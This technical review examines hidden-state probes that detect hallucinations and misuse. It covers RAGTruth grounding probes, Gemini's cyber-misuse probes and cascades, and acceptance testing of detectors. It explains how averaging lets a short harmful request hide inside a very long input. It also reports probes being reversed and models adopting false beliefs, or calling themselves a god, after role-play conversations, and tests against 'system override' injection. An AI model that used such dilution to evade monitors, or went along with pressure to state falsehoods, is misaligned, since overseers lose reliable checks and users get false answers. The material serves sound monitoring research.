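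These errors are easy to detect if a model told to invent a detail does so in a recognisable way, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. They also built a harder set called ContraTales, in which the last sentence of a story contradicts an earlier one, such as when a man who has been bald for years goes for a haircut. On this set, the probe scored about 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one. If half the endings are contradictions, as the paired design suggests, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so the smaller observer's result is modest.

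Further training the 9-billion-parameter observer on 1,000 correct story endings raised its score from 0.75 to 0.89. Those endings came from the same collection as the test, so the observer may have been trained on some of the correct test endings, which could account for part of the gain.

### The Grounding Probe, step by step

The Grounding Probe, from October 2026, is the most thorough test of an observer so far. O'Neill and colleagues had published the idea the year before, though *Grounding Probes* presents it as new. The paper's main contribution is to train and test on RAGTruth, which contains natural errors rather than deliberately created ones.

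The detector works as follows:

1. Join the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer into one text.
2. Run the text through the observer once, without having it write anything.
3. Take the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle and average them.
4. Rescale each number in the average by its usual mean and spread, then reduce the list to 512 components.
5. Put the components into a logistic regression, which outputs the probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

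The third step leaves out the tokens of the passages because good and bad answers to the same question share them.

The fourth step uses principal component analysis to stop the probe from memorising its training data. The analysis finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most and keeps the position along each. With 15,090 labelled answers and a 14-billion-parameter observer, a probe on all 5,120 numbers in each hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on new answers. Using 512 components instead raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894 and almost closed the gap with the training score.

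Using all the numbers with a stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better than reducing the list to 512 components, scoring 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers compared with 0.879 to 0.894. The researchers kept the 512 components because they require no search for the right penalty.

The last two steps also collapse into a single weighted sum. Rescaling, reducing and adding up are all linear, so a developer can multiply their weights together in advance and compute

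p = σ(v·h + c)

where h is the averaged hidden state, v is the combined list of weights and c is a constant. Nearly all the time therefore goes into running the observer.

The table gives results on 2,700 test answers, 35% of them bad. Times are for an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and F1 scores use a threshold of 0.5. LettuceDetect, the text-only detector mentioned earlier that marks unsupported words, was also trained on RAGTruth.

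| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect with Qwen2.5 3B | 0.915 | 0.809 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect with Qwen2.5 14B | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms |

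The smallest observer takes less than a third as long as the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model, and its AUROC is only 0.015 lower. For most products, the larger model's extra time would be hard to justify.

### A judge, a text-only detector, or both

Asking the observer whether the answer is supported would be simpler than using a probe, but it worked less well. The researchers measured the probability that each of the same four models gave to "Yes" when asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported. AUROC was 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model.

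They take this as evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's verdict. That may be true, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned from 15,090 examples how RAGTruth's annotators decide what counts as unsupported, while the judge got one untuned prompt and no examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge scored below chance, which suggests a problem with the prompt. A fairer comparison would be with the same model retrained as a judge on the same labels. In the earlier tests by Liu and colleagues, a retrained judge beat the probes. A company could also use a much larger commercial model as the judge, an option the study didn't test.

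LettuceDetect is a stronger baseline because it was trained on the same labels as the probe. The probe ranks answers better, but LettuceDetect has the higher F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The probe's advantage is largest on summaries, where it scores 0.838 to LettuceDetect's 0.746, perhaps because a summary can misstate its source in words that look faithful. LettuceDetect is slightly ahead on restaurant records.

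Since the two detectors make different mistakes, combining them helps. The researchers used a weighted average:

score = 0.45 × LettuceDetect + 0.55 × Grounding Probe

This raised AUROC by 0.060 over LettuceDetect alone, with a 95% interval of 0.050 to 0.070. They chose the weights using the test answers, which slightly inflates the result. With equal weights, AUROC hardly changed but F1 fell from 0.820 to 0.804.

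The times for the combined detectors assume that both run at once on separate processors. In a trial on a machine with two A100s, running them this way took a third longer than the time listed in the table. Running one after the other takes the sum of their times, about 280 ms for the larger pair, which is still far quicker than generating several more answers to compare.

The researchers also tried a cascade, in which LettuceDetect and some simple text measures were used to classify the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones went to the probe. This improved AUROC over LettuceDetect alone, but F1 at the best threshold fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The two detectors use the scale from 0 to 1 differently, so no single threshold suited both groups of scores. A product could use a separate threshold for each stage, but the researchers didn't test this.

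### Answers from models outside the training data

An observer should work on text from any model, which is the reason to use one. All six models in the test had also written training answers, so the researchers retrained the probe, leaving out one model's answers each time. With the amount of training data held equal, the average AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher without the tested model's own answers, a negligible difference.

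But the probe's training data still included the test prompts with other models' answers. When the researchers removed those prompts too, the average change was −0.003, and the changes for individual models ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. Testing the probe on a model absent from its training data therefore seems to reduce performance by about 0.02 at most.

This holds for models like the ones in the test. All six date from 2023, and three are Llama 2 models of different sizes, so the probe trained on two close relatives whenever one of these was left out. A leading model of 2026 makes fewer and probably subtler errors. The results by model suggest that this matters:

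| Model that wrote the answers | Bad answers | Probe AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10% | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46% | 0.916 | 0.934 |

The probe does worst on the two closed models, the kind of model an observer is meant for. GPT-4's score is uncertain because the test included only 42 of its bad answers. Each row also still pools the three RAGTruth tasks, which inflates every score.

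At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 on these two models was only about 0.40. A detector would get that score if, for example, it caught 60% of the bad answers and 30% of its flags were correct. One cause of the low F1 is that training gave good and bad answers equal total weight, as if half of all answers were bad, so the probe's scores are too high when only a tenth are. The combined detector did better, with an F1 of 0.56 to 0.58. A higher threshold would probably also help, but the product team would need labelled answers from its own model to choose one.

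### Transfer to new data, and the Samsung results

The researchers also tested the probe on HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated text, without further training. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The dialogue result is understandable because RAGTruth contains no dialogue. The summary result is more worrying because the probe's AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.17 even though RAGTruth includes summaries.

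The seemingly strong question-answering result comes from an easy part of HaluEval, where a detector can do well by picking up something quite simple. The false answers there were deliberately generated with a language model, and Aiersilan found that a single number measuring how widely a model's first layer spreads its attention could separate them from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94.

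Even the weakest of these scores is well above the near-chance scores of the probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD. The two studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters most.

A likely cause is that RAGTruth's labels record whether answers are supported, while SQuAD's record whether they are correct. HaluEval's labels are closer to RAGTruth's. *Grounding Probes* tests the reverse mismatch, using probes trained on whether answers were correct, without any passages. These probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, although most of them were trained on 428,619 examples. They also differed in layer, precision and number of components. The number of components was the largest of these differences, and after allowing for it, the probes were still 0.080 to 0.208 behind.

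Averaging over the answer's tokens, instead of reading only the last one, probably helped too. The Grounding Probe also had more training data. A probe on a model's own hidden states normally trains only on that model's answers, about 2,500 per model in RAGTruth's training set, while a probe on an observer model can train on all 15,090.

Training on several tasks doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make probes transfer. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes failed to transfer between tasks and suggested that a mixture of many tasks might fix this, but Dubanowska and colleagues' probes did no better on SQuAD after training on all three RAGTruth tasks together.

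There is no good reason to think the observer itself explains the difference. A direct test would train one probe on an open model's own hidden states and another on an observer's, with the same answers, labels and averaging. The Grounding Probe states that this test has not been run, so the effect on detection of doing without the original model's hidden states remains unmeasured for grounded answers.

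### Errors when there is no document

An observer model can compare an answer with a source document if it is given one. Otherwise, a detector of factual errors has to rely on what the observer learned in training, and a company will often want to check a model that has learned much more than the observer.

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe trained to detect invented names, dates and citations in one model's answers also works on answers from other models. They trained one LoRA probe for each of five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and ran each probe on answers written by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the answers of the probe's own model. Labeled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those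 of Llama 3.1 8B.

This loss is small, so much of the signal must be available to any model that reads the text. We would expect a larger loss if probes worked by detecting the writer's own uncertainty, which an observer can't see. An exact date in the biography of an obscure person, for example, is suspicious whoever wrote it.

Two further results weaken the case for using a small model as the detector. Larger models made better detectors, although they also had more adapter weights to train, and every detector did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller detector has never learned and so can't distinguish from invented ones.

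In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model of similar size (mostly 7 to 9 billion parameters). On the full test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked just as well.

The reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so predicting one model's errors helps considerably in predicting the other's. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths. Using another model of similar strength therefore loses some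 information about what the answering model remembers, but apparently none about whether it can solve a problem.

The results change when the writer is stronger than the observer. In an example with invented numbers, the writer gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the observer would get 300 wrong, and a detector flags every question the observer would get wrong.

| | Writer is right | Writer is wrong |
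|---|---|---|
| Observer would be right | 680 | 20 |
| Observer would be wrong | 220 | 80 |

The models agree on 76% of the questions, and the detector catches 80 of the 100 errors. But it raises 300 flags, so only 27% of them are correct. If the writer were no better than the observer, with 300 errors, 200 of them shared with the observer, 67% of the flags would be correct. As the writer gets better, more of the flags reflect gaps in the observer's knowledge rather than errors by the writer.

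An observer that also reads the answer can do better. For the 20 errors in the top row, it has the right answer, so it can detect the conflict. In the bottom row it has nothing to compare the answer with, so it can separate the 80 errors from the 220 correct answers only by clues in the text, such as a contradiction or an oddly precise detail about an obscure subject. Even those clues may be missing if the writer has learned to state its errors as plainly as its facts.

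The studies don't show how often this happens with current commercial models. The largest text-generating model in Obeso and colleagues' test had 70 billion parameters, and Ashuach and colleagues' main tests used much smaller models. O'Neill and colleagues say they haven't tested their detector on claims that go beyond the source.

A company can avoid much of the problem by searching for relevant documents after the model has answered and giving them to the observer along with the answer. The observer must still interpret the documents correctly, but it doesn't need to have learned the facts in training. This requires an extra search, and the observer may flag an answer only because the search missed the right document.

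## Google's Gemini probes: a detector in production, for misuse

A model's developer doesn't need an observer, because it can read the model's hidden states in the live product. Google does this with Gemini, but its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than false answers. The engineering is still relevant here, because a truthfulness detector would also have to handle very long texts and keep false alarms rare at an affordable cost.

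*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's research on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. The probes read the user's prompt at a layer halfway through the model. The findings informed Google's deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, but the published error rates come from test sets, not the live service.

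Harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble harmless ones, because defenders ask about the same techniques as attackers. Checking every prompt with a second language model might double the cost of running the product. The researchers estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model check.

### How averaging hides a short request in a long input

The basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. In a simple example, ordinary tokens score −1, the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +9, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 9 − 80 × 1) / 100 = +1, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.9998. A harmless prompt averages −1, so no practical threshold could separate the two.

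A probe can avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score. In the example, the highest score for any 10-token window is +9 at either text length.

But taking the maximum gives a long harmless input more chances to score high by accident. If one window in a million exceeded the threshold by chance, and the windows were independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would be flagged 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would be flagged 59% of the time.

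The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines averaging with the maximum. A small neural network first processes each token's hidden state. The probe then computes a value v for each token, which measures how harmful it looks, and a weight α, which sets how much it counts. The score of a 10-token window is

Σαv / Σα

and the score of the prompt is that of its highest window. A single odd token usually matters less than it would under a plain maximum, because the other nine pull the average down.

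The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. They made the long test inputs by adding code from public repositories to short prompts. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
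| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a checker | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The averaged linear probe worked fairly well on short attacks but missed almost every long one. The probe based on single tokens caught all the long attacks but flagged four in five ordinary long inputs. The selected probe avoided both problems and missed 3.0% of long attacks. That figure is rough because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 230 long attacks, in which case the probe would have missed seven.

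The linear baseline may be weaker than necessary because, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge, their training settings suited larger probes. On other datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.944. Better training would probably not have fixed the dilution, though, since the larger attention probe still missed 88% of the long attacks.

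Adding long inputs to the training data also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory. A team training one probe might accept that. The Google team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Changing the design reduced the error about 13 times as much as choosing among starting points did, so a team with limited time would do better to compare designs first.

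### A threshold that weighs three kinds of error

To choose the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and wᵢ is its weight. False flags on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false flags on difficult harmless requests 2. One such request is for an explanation of how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

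The validation data listed for setting the threshold contain only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affects only the final scoring. With the other two weights, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 6% of attacks has an error of (50 × 1 + 5 × 6) / 55 = 1.45%. A stricter threshold that flags 0.3% and misses 10% has an error of 1.18%, so the rule selects it. Allowing one more percentage point of false flags lowers the error only if it reduces missed attacks by more than 10 points.

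The researchers chose these weights by judgement and changed them after seeing results. With an earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, the selected design flagged only 0.4% of long ordinary inputs, but it missed 17% of short attacks and 10% of long ones.

Another product can't simply copy the weights, because they apply to rates and their meaning depends on how common the bad cases are. Let π be the share of bad cases, m the harm of missing one, and f the harm of a false flag. Weights of 5 and 50 then minimise the expected harm if

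m / f = (1 − π) / (10π)

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the error weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false flag. If 10% of a product's answers are wrong, the same weights imply that a missed error is slightly less harmful than a false flag, a ratio few hospitals or banks would accept.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Attacks are rare, so most flags are false alarms. The selected probe flags about 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and catches 91% of short attacks. If a million short prompts included 100 attacks, the probe would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless prompts.

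A cascade reduces this problem. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

Combining the two can beat the language model alone if the probe makes fewer mistakes on the cases it is sure about. The numbers here are invented:

| | Probe is sure | Probe is unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
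| Prompts | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the probe decides | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Errors if the language model decides | 14 | 8 | 22 |

The cascade makes 9 + 8 = 17 errors and calls the language model 80 times instead of 1,000.

Kramár and colleagues find the best pair of thresholds by first sending every case to the language model. They then assign cases to the probe step by step, working inwards from the lowest and highest scores. At each step they move the threshold whose change adds the least error, or removes the most, for each call saved.

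A cascade that used the probe and sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. The researchers estimate that the cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case. The error bars overlap, and the researchers used the test data to trace the trade-off between cost and error, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. There is good evidence that a cascade can come close to the language model's accuracy for far less money, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

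The overall error rates also call for caution because they can't be reproduced from the stated weights alone. The published totals are 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash, but applying those weights to the separate error rates in the same table gives about 4.2% and 3.1%. The researchers must have combined the results in some further way. Flash has the lower error rate in both calculations.

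The mismatch of scales that hurt the cascade in *Grounding Probes* doesn't arise here, because the language model returns a verdict instead of a score. No detector in the study, including the cascades, reliably stops people who deliberately try to evade it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic built for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a probe combined with a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. These probes also score the answer while the model writes it, as a truthfulness detector would have to do. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one stray high score can't flag a whole exchange.

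Google tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which a detector scores live traffic but its decisions don't reach users. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and needed an eighth of the computation of a cascade without probes. A product team could test a truthfulness detector the same way to learn how often it flags output before showing any flags to users.

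### What carries over to truthfulness

Dilution also affects truthfulness detection. The Grounding Probe averages over the whole answer, so one invented date in an answer of several thousand tokens has little effect on the result. Tests on RAGTruth would hardly reveal this because its answers are short. Flagging individual tokens avoids dilution, but false alarms accumulate over a long answer, so averaging over short windows is worth testing as a compromise.

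The new designs offer less for short texts. Kramár and colleagues also tested them on TruthfulQA with Gemma 2 9B. Their selected design had a median AUROC of 0.93, the same as logistic regression, and the best design reached 0.95. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so these scores don't show whether the probes transfer to other subjects, which truthfulness probes usually fail to do.

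Truthfulness is much harder to label than misuse. A security expert can usually judge a request by reading it, but checking a claim about an obscure scientist requires looking it up.

A harmful request also contains most of the evidence that it is harmful, while a wrong date may look exactly like a right one. If the answering model never learned the correct date, the second-stage language model may not have learned it either, so the second stage of a truthfulness cascade would often need a search or a supplied document.

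It would probably also send far more cases to the second stage. The best detectors of invented details in long answers have an AUROC of about 0.90. If the scores of correct and wrong details follow bell curves of equal width, a first stage that catches 95% of the errors also flags 43% of the correct details. With 10% of details wrong, 48% of all details would go to the second stage, compared with 8% or less in the Gemini study. This would still be a worthwhile saving, but it would cut the cost of checking everything by about half rather than by 98%.

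False positives may do less harm in a truthfulness detector, however, because it can simply mark a date for checking, whereas a misuse detector can stop a legitimate user from getting any help. A product that only marks text can therefore tolerate a higher false positive rate than Google can.

### When a conversation reverses the probe

Detectors in chat products also have to work after many turns. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, but its training data included only 41 such conversations. A conversation can even reverse a factuality probe's ranking.

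In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each with both answers, and trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's score. This margin is positive if the probe ranks the answers correctly and negative if it ranks them backwards.

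In a first test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and included a few wrong answers in the conversation. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe might have learned which answer fit the situation instead of which was true, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data.

They then inserted two existing conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The improved probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but it ranked answers about the conversation's own topic backwards. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell as well:

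| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 78% | not applicable | 0% |

A detector that fails this way would classify false answers as true just as the model starts to give them. The chakras conversation is the better evidence, because people disagree about the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness.

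The probe also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. When they staged an argument between two models, the scores swung with the side Gemma was playing. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is adapting to a role, not changing what it knows. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so results from very small models may make detectors look more stable than they are.

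The study covers few conversations, and the main ones involve role-play or pressure on the model to abandon its usual answers. On Qwen3 14B, the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test, because that model didn't answer the subtler questions reliably even without a conversation. An ordinary exchange about a refund may not disturb a probe, but the risk is greater when a user keeps pressing a false belief and the model begins to go along with it.

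One possible remedy is to extract each claim from the answer and score it in a new context without the conversation. The probe ranked the topic questions correctly before the conversations began, so this might work for claims that make sense on their own. It would require another run of the model, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test it as a way to detect errors.

### The public record of live probes

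A limited search in October 2026 found no public account of a live service that uses a hidden-state probe to detect truthfulness or hallucination. The search did not cover the product pages of OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and a company can run a detector without announcing it. The probes documented in live use detect other things.

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses one of them to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the probe marks names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses so that Rakuten can filter them out before further processing. It uses a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, as an observer.

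For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probe on artificial messages and then tested it on real ones. Probes on sparse autoencoder features generalized better to the real messages than probes on the raw hidden states. The probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model. However, a smaller text classifier trained for the task did as well or better, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the matches.

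Goodfire splits messages into overlapping pieces of at most 128 tokens, because hidden states grow larger as a text gets longer and this can interfere with a probe. A piece that short is enough to recognise a phone number but often not an unsupported claim, since the passage that should support the claim may be thousands of tokens away.

Goodfire's hallucination probes are closer than Google's misuse probes to flagging unreliable output, but Prasad and colleagues present them as research. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire said that the company's techniques for using a model's internals to guide training are immature, and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet. Their warning is about training, and a probe that only monitors a finished model carries less risk.

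Companies can also add hallucination checks to the software that serves their models. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* introduces HaluGate, which looks for claims in an answer that contradict or go beyond the data a tool returned. HaluGate is meant for live products, but its announcement does not show how well a hidden-state detector performs in one.

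## Testing a detector, setting its threshold and keeping it valid

Since no public record of a live truthfulness detector is available to copy, a company has to find out for itself whether one works on its own product. An acceptance test for this has six steps:

1. Define the error that the detector should flag.
2. Label outputs from the product itself.
3. Hold out whole topics, tasks and time periods.
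4. Compare the detector with simple rules and text-only detectors.
5. Set the threshold at the live base rate.
6. Run the detector silently before showing any flags.

Computer code is a good example because running a program shows objectively whether it does what it should. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested six detectors this way.

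### Defining and labelling the error

Campos and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem. Each model then judged whether its own programs were correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". A detector could predict either whether the program is correct, meaning that it passes all the benchmark's tests, or whether the verdict is correct, meaning that the model accepted a working program or rejected a faulty one. The first target is needed for choosing which programs to test, and the second for using the model as a code reviewer. The same signal can suit one target and not the other. For example, the probability that a model gave to its own answer predicted fairly well whether a program worked, but predicted poorly whether the verdict was right.

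Tests can miss errors, but they label outputs consistently. Most products have no such tests and rely on people or another model for labels. Labelling mistakes matter a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches them all but also marks 2% of the correct outputs as wrong. That adds about 20 correct outputs to the labelled errors, so about half of the labelled errors are actually correct. A second reviewer should at least check everything the first one marks as wrong.

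### Holding out tasks and languages

Campos and colleagues put all programs for the same problem in either the training or the test data. They then created two shifts between training and test data. In the first, they trained detectors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on one of the other two languages. The second shift was between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

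The table compares three of the six detectors. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its answer, and needs no labels for training. The ordinary probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the "Yes" or "No". The value probe reads only a small part of that hidden state, which Campos and colleagues found by swapping parts of hidden states between programs:

h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

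Here h_b and h_s are the hidden states for two programs, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of their difference that lies along six directions. Training chooses these directions so that, after the swap, the model gives the first program the second program's verdict. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six resulting numbers.

| Target and detector (AUROC) | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
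|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Program, ordinary probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Program, value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Verdict, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Verdict, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Verdict, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For program correctness, the ordinary probe's lead over confidence fell in a new language. On Qwen3-Coder it fell from 0.12 to 0.035, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. On gpt-oss it fell from 0.16 to almost nothing. The value probe and two other hidden-state methods stayed about 0.05 ahead of confidence on Qwen3-Coder, but no trained method was significantly ahead on gpt-oss.

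On Qwen3-Coder, the value probe held up best for the verdict. Replacing its learned directions with six random ones gave scores of only 0.48 to 0.61, so the advantage came from the particular directions, not from using fewer numbers. On gpt-oss, the value probe was no better than the ordinary probe, though both scored well above confidence.

Changing the benchmark lowered scores more than changing the programming language did. Verdict detectors trained on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-Coder scored 0.45 to 0.49 on BigCodeBench, below both guessing and confidence (0.55). A team that tested only on held-out programming languages might have approved a detector that fails on a new kind of task. Detectors of program correctness transferred better, scoring 0.58 to 0.66, about the same as detectors trained on BigCodeBench.

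Much of that transfer came from recognising hard problems. On Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used only the problem, before the model had written any code, scored 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that used the hidden state after the model had processed the program. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every detector scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled programs from different problems. These detectors can help decide which problems need testing, but they are poor at choosing the best of ten programs for one problem.

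The study did not hold out later time periods. A product team can do so by training on older traffic and testing on the latest month, which will contain new questions, new documents and facts that have changed.

### Comparing with cheaper signals

The comparison should include naive rules, like the one that flagged every restaurant description in RAGTruth, as well as token probabilities and a trained text-only detector. If the product already uses some of these, the test should measure how much the probe improves on them, because a probe can do well by itself and still not be worth adding. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output signals into one strong detector and then added hidden states, which raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

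Labels are also fairly objective for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared each call with a reference answer and counted a wrong tool, a wrong argument or a missing call as an error. They used 96 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering office work, banking, travel and messaging, and kept all steps of a task together when splitting the data. They trained the probes only on ordinary runs but also tested them under three hostile conditions.

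The table gives AUROCs for ordinary runs and for the system override condition. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens as it writes the call.

| Model | Ordinary, probe | Ordinary, entropy | System override, probe | System override, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.782 |
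| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Entropy scored higher than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, but only the gap for Qwen2.5-14B under system override was statistically significant in the main test. The probes were also fairly weak, since they read the last layer, which is often not the best one, and had 1,027 training steps across all three models. Still, entropy requires no labels, so a team would have no reason to prefer these probes for checking calls.

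Entropy can't detect every tool error, though. In 311 of the 4,147 steps, the model didn't make a call it should have, so there were no tokens to measure. A probe can still give a score at those steps, but Bhandari and Lingthep left those steps out of the comparison.

### How many outputs to label

The rarer the errors, the more outputs a team has to label. To find k errors at a base rate π, it has to label about k/π randomly chosen outputs. At a base rate of 2%, finding 100 errors takes about 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 labelled outputs. At three minutes each, that is 250 hours of work.

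Even 100 errors give only a rough estimate of recall. If the detector flags 70 of them, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points either way. With 1,000 labelled outputs and 20 errors, the margin would be 20 points.

A false positive rate is easier to measure because correct outputs are plentiful, but a perfect result on a small sample proves little. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false flags among n correct outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

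f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector flags none of 300 correct outputs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the detector catches 70% of them, a false positive rate of 1% means that only 59% of flags are correct, while a rate of zero means that all of them are. A sample of 300 correct outputs is too small to distinguish these two cases. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct outputs without a false flag.

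These formulas assume that the outputs are independent. Ten answers from the same faulty document may all contain the same error, so they provide less information than ten answers from different documents. A team can account for this by resampling whole documents or tasks when it calculates the margin, as the code study and the tool study did.

### Choosing a threshold and running silently

The labelled sample also shows how high to set the threshold. To reach a precision P at recall r and base rate π, the false positive rate can be at most

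f = rπ(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))

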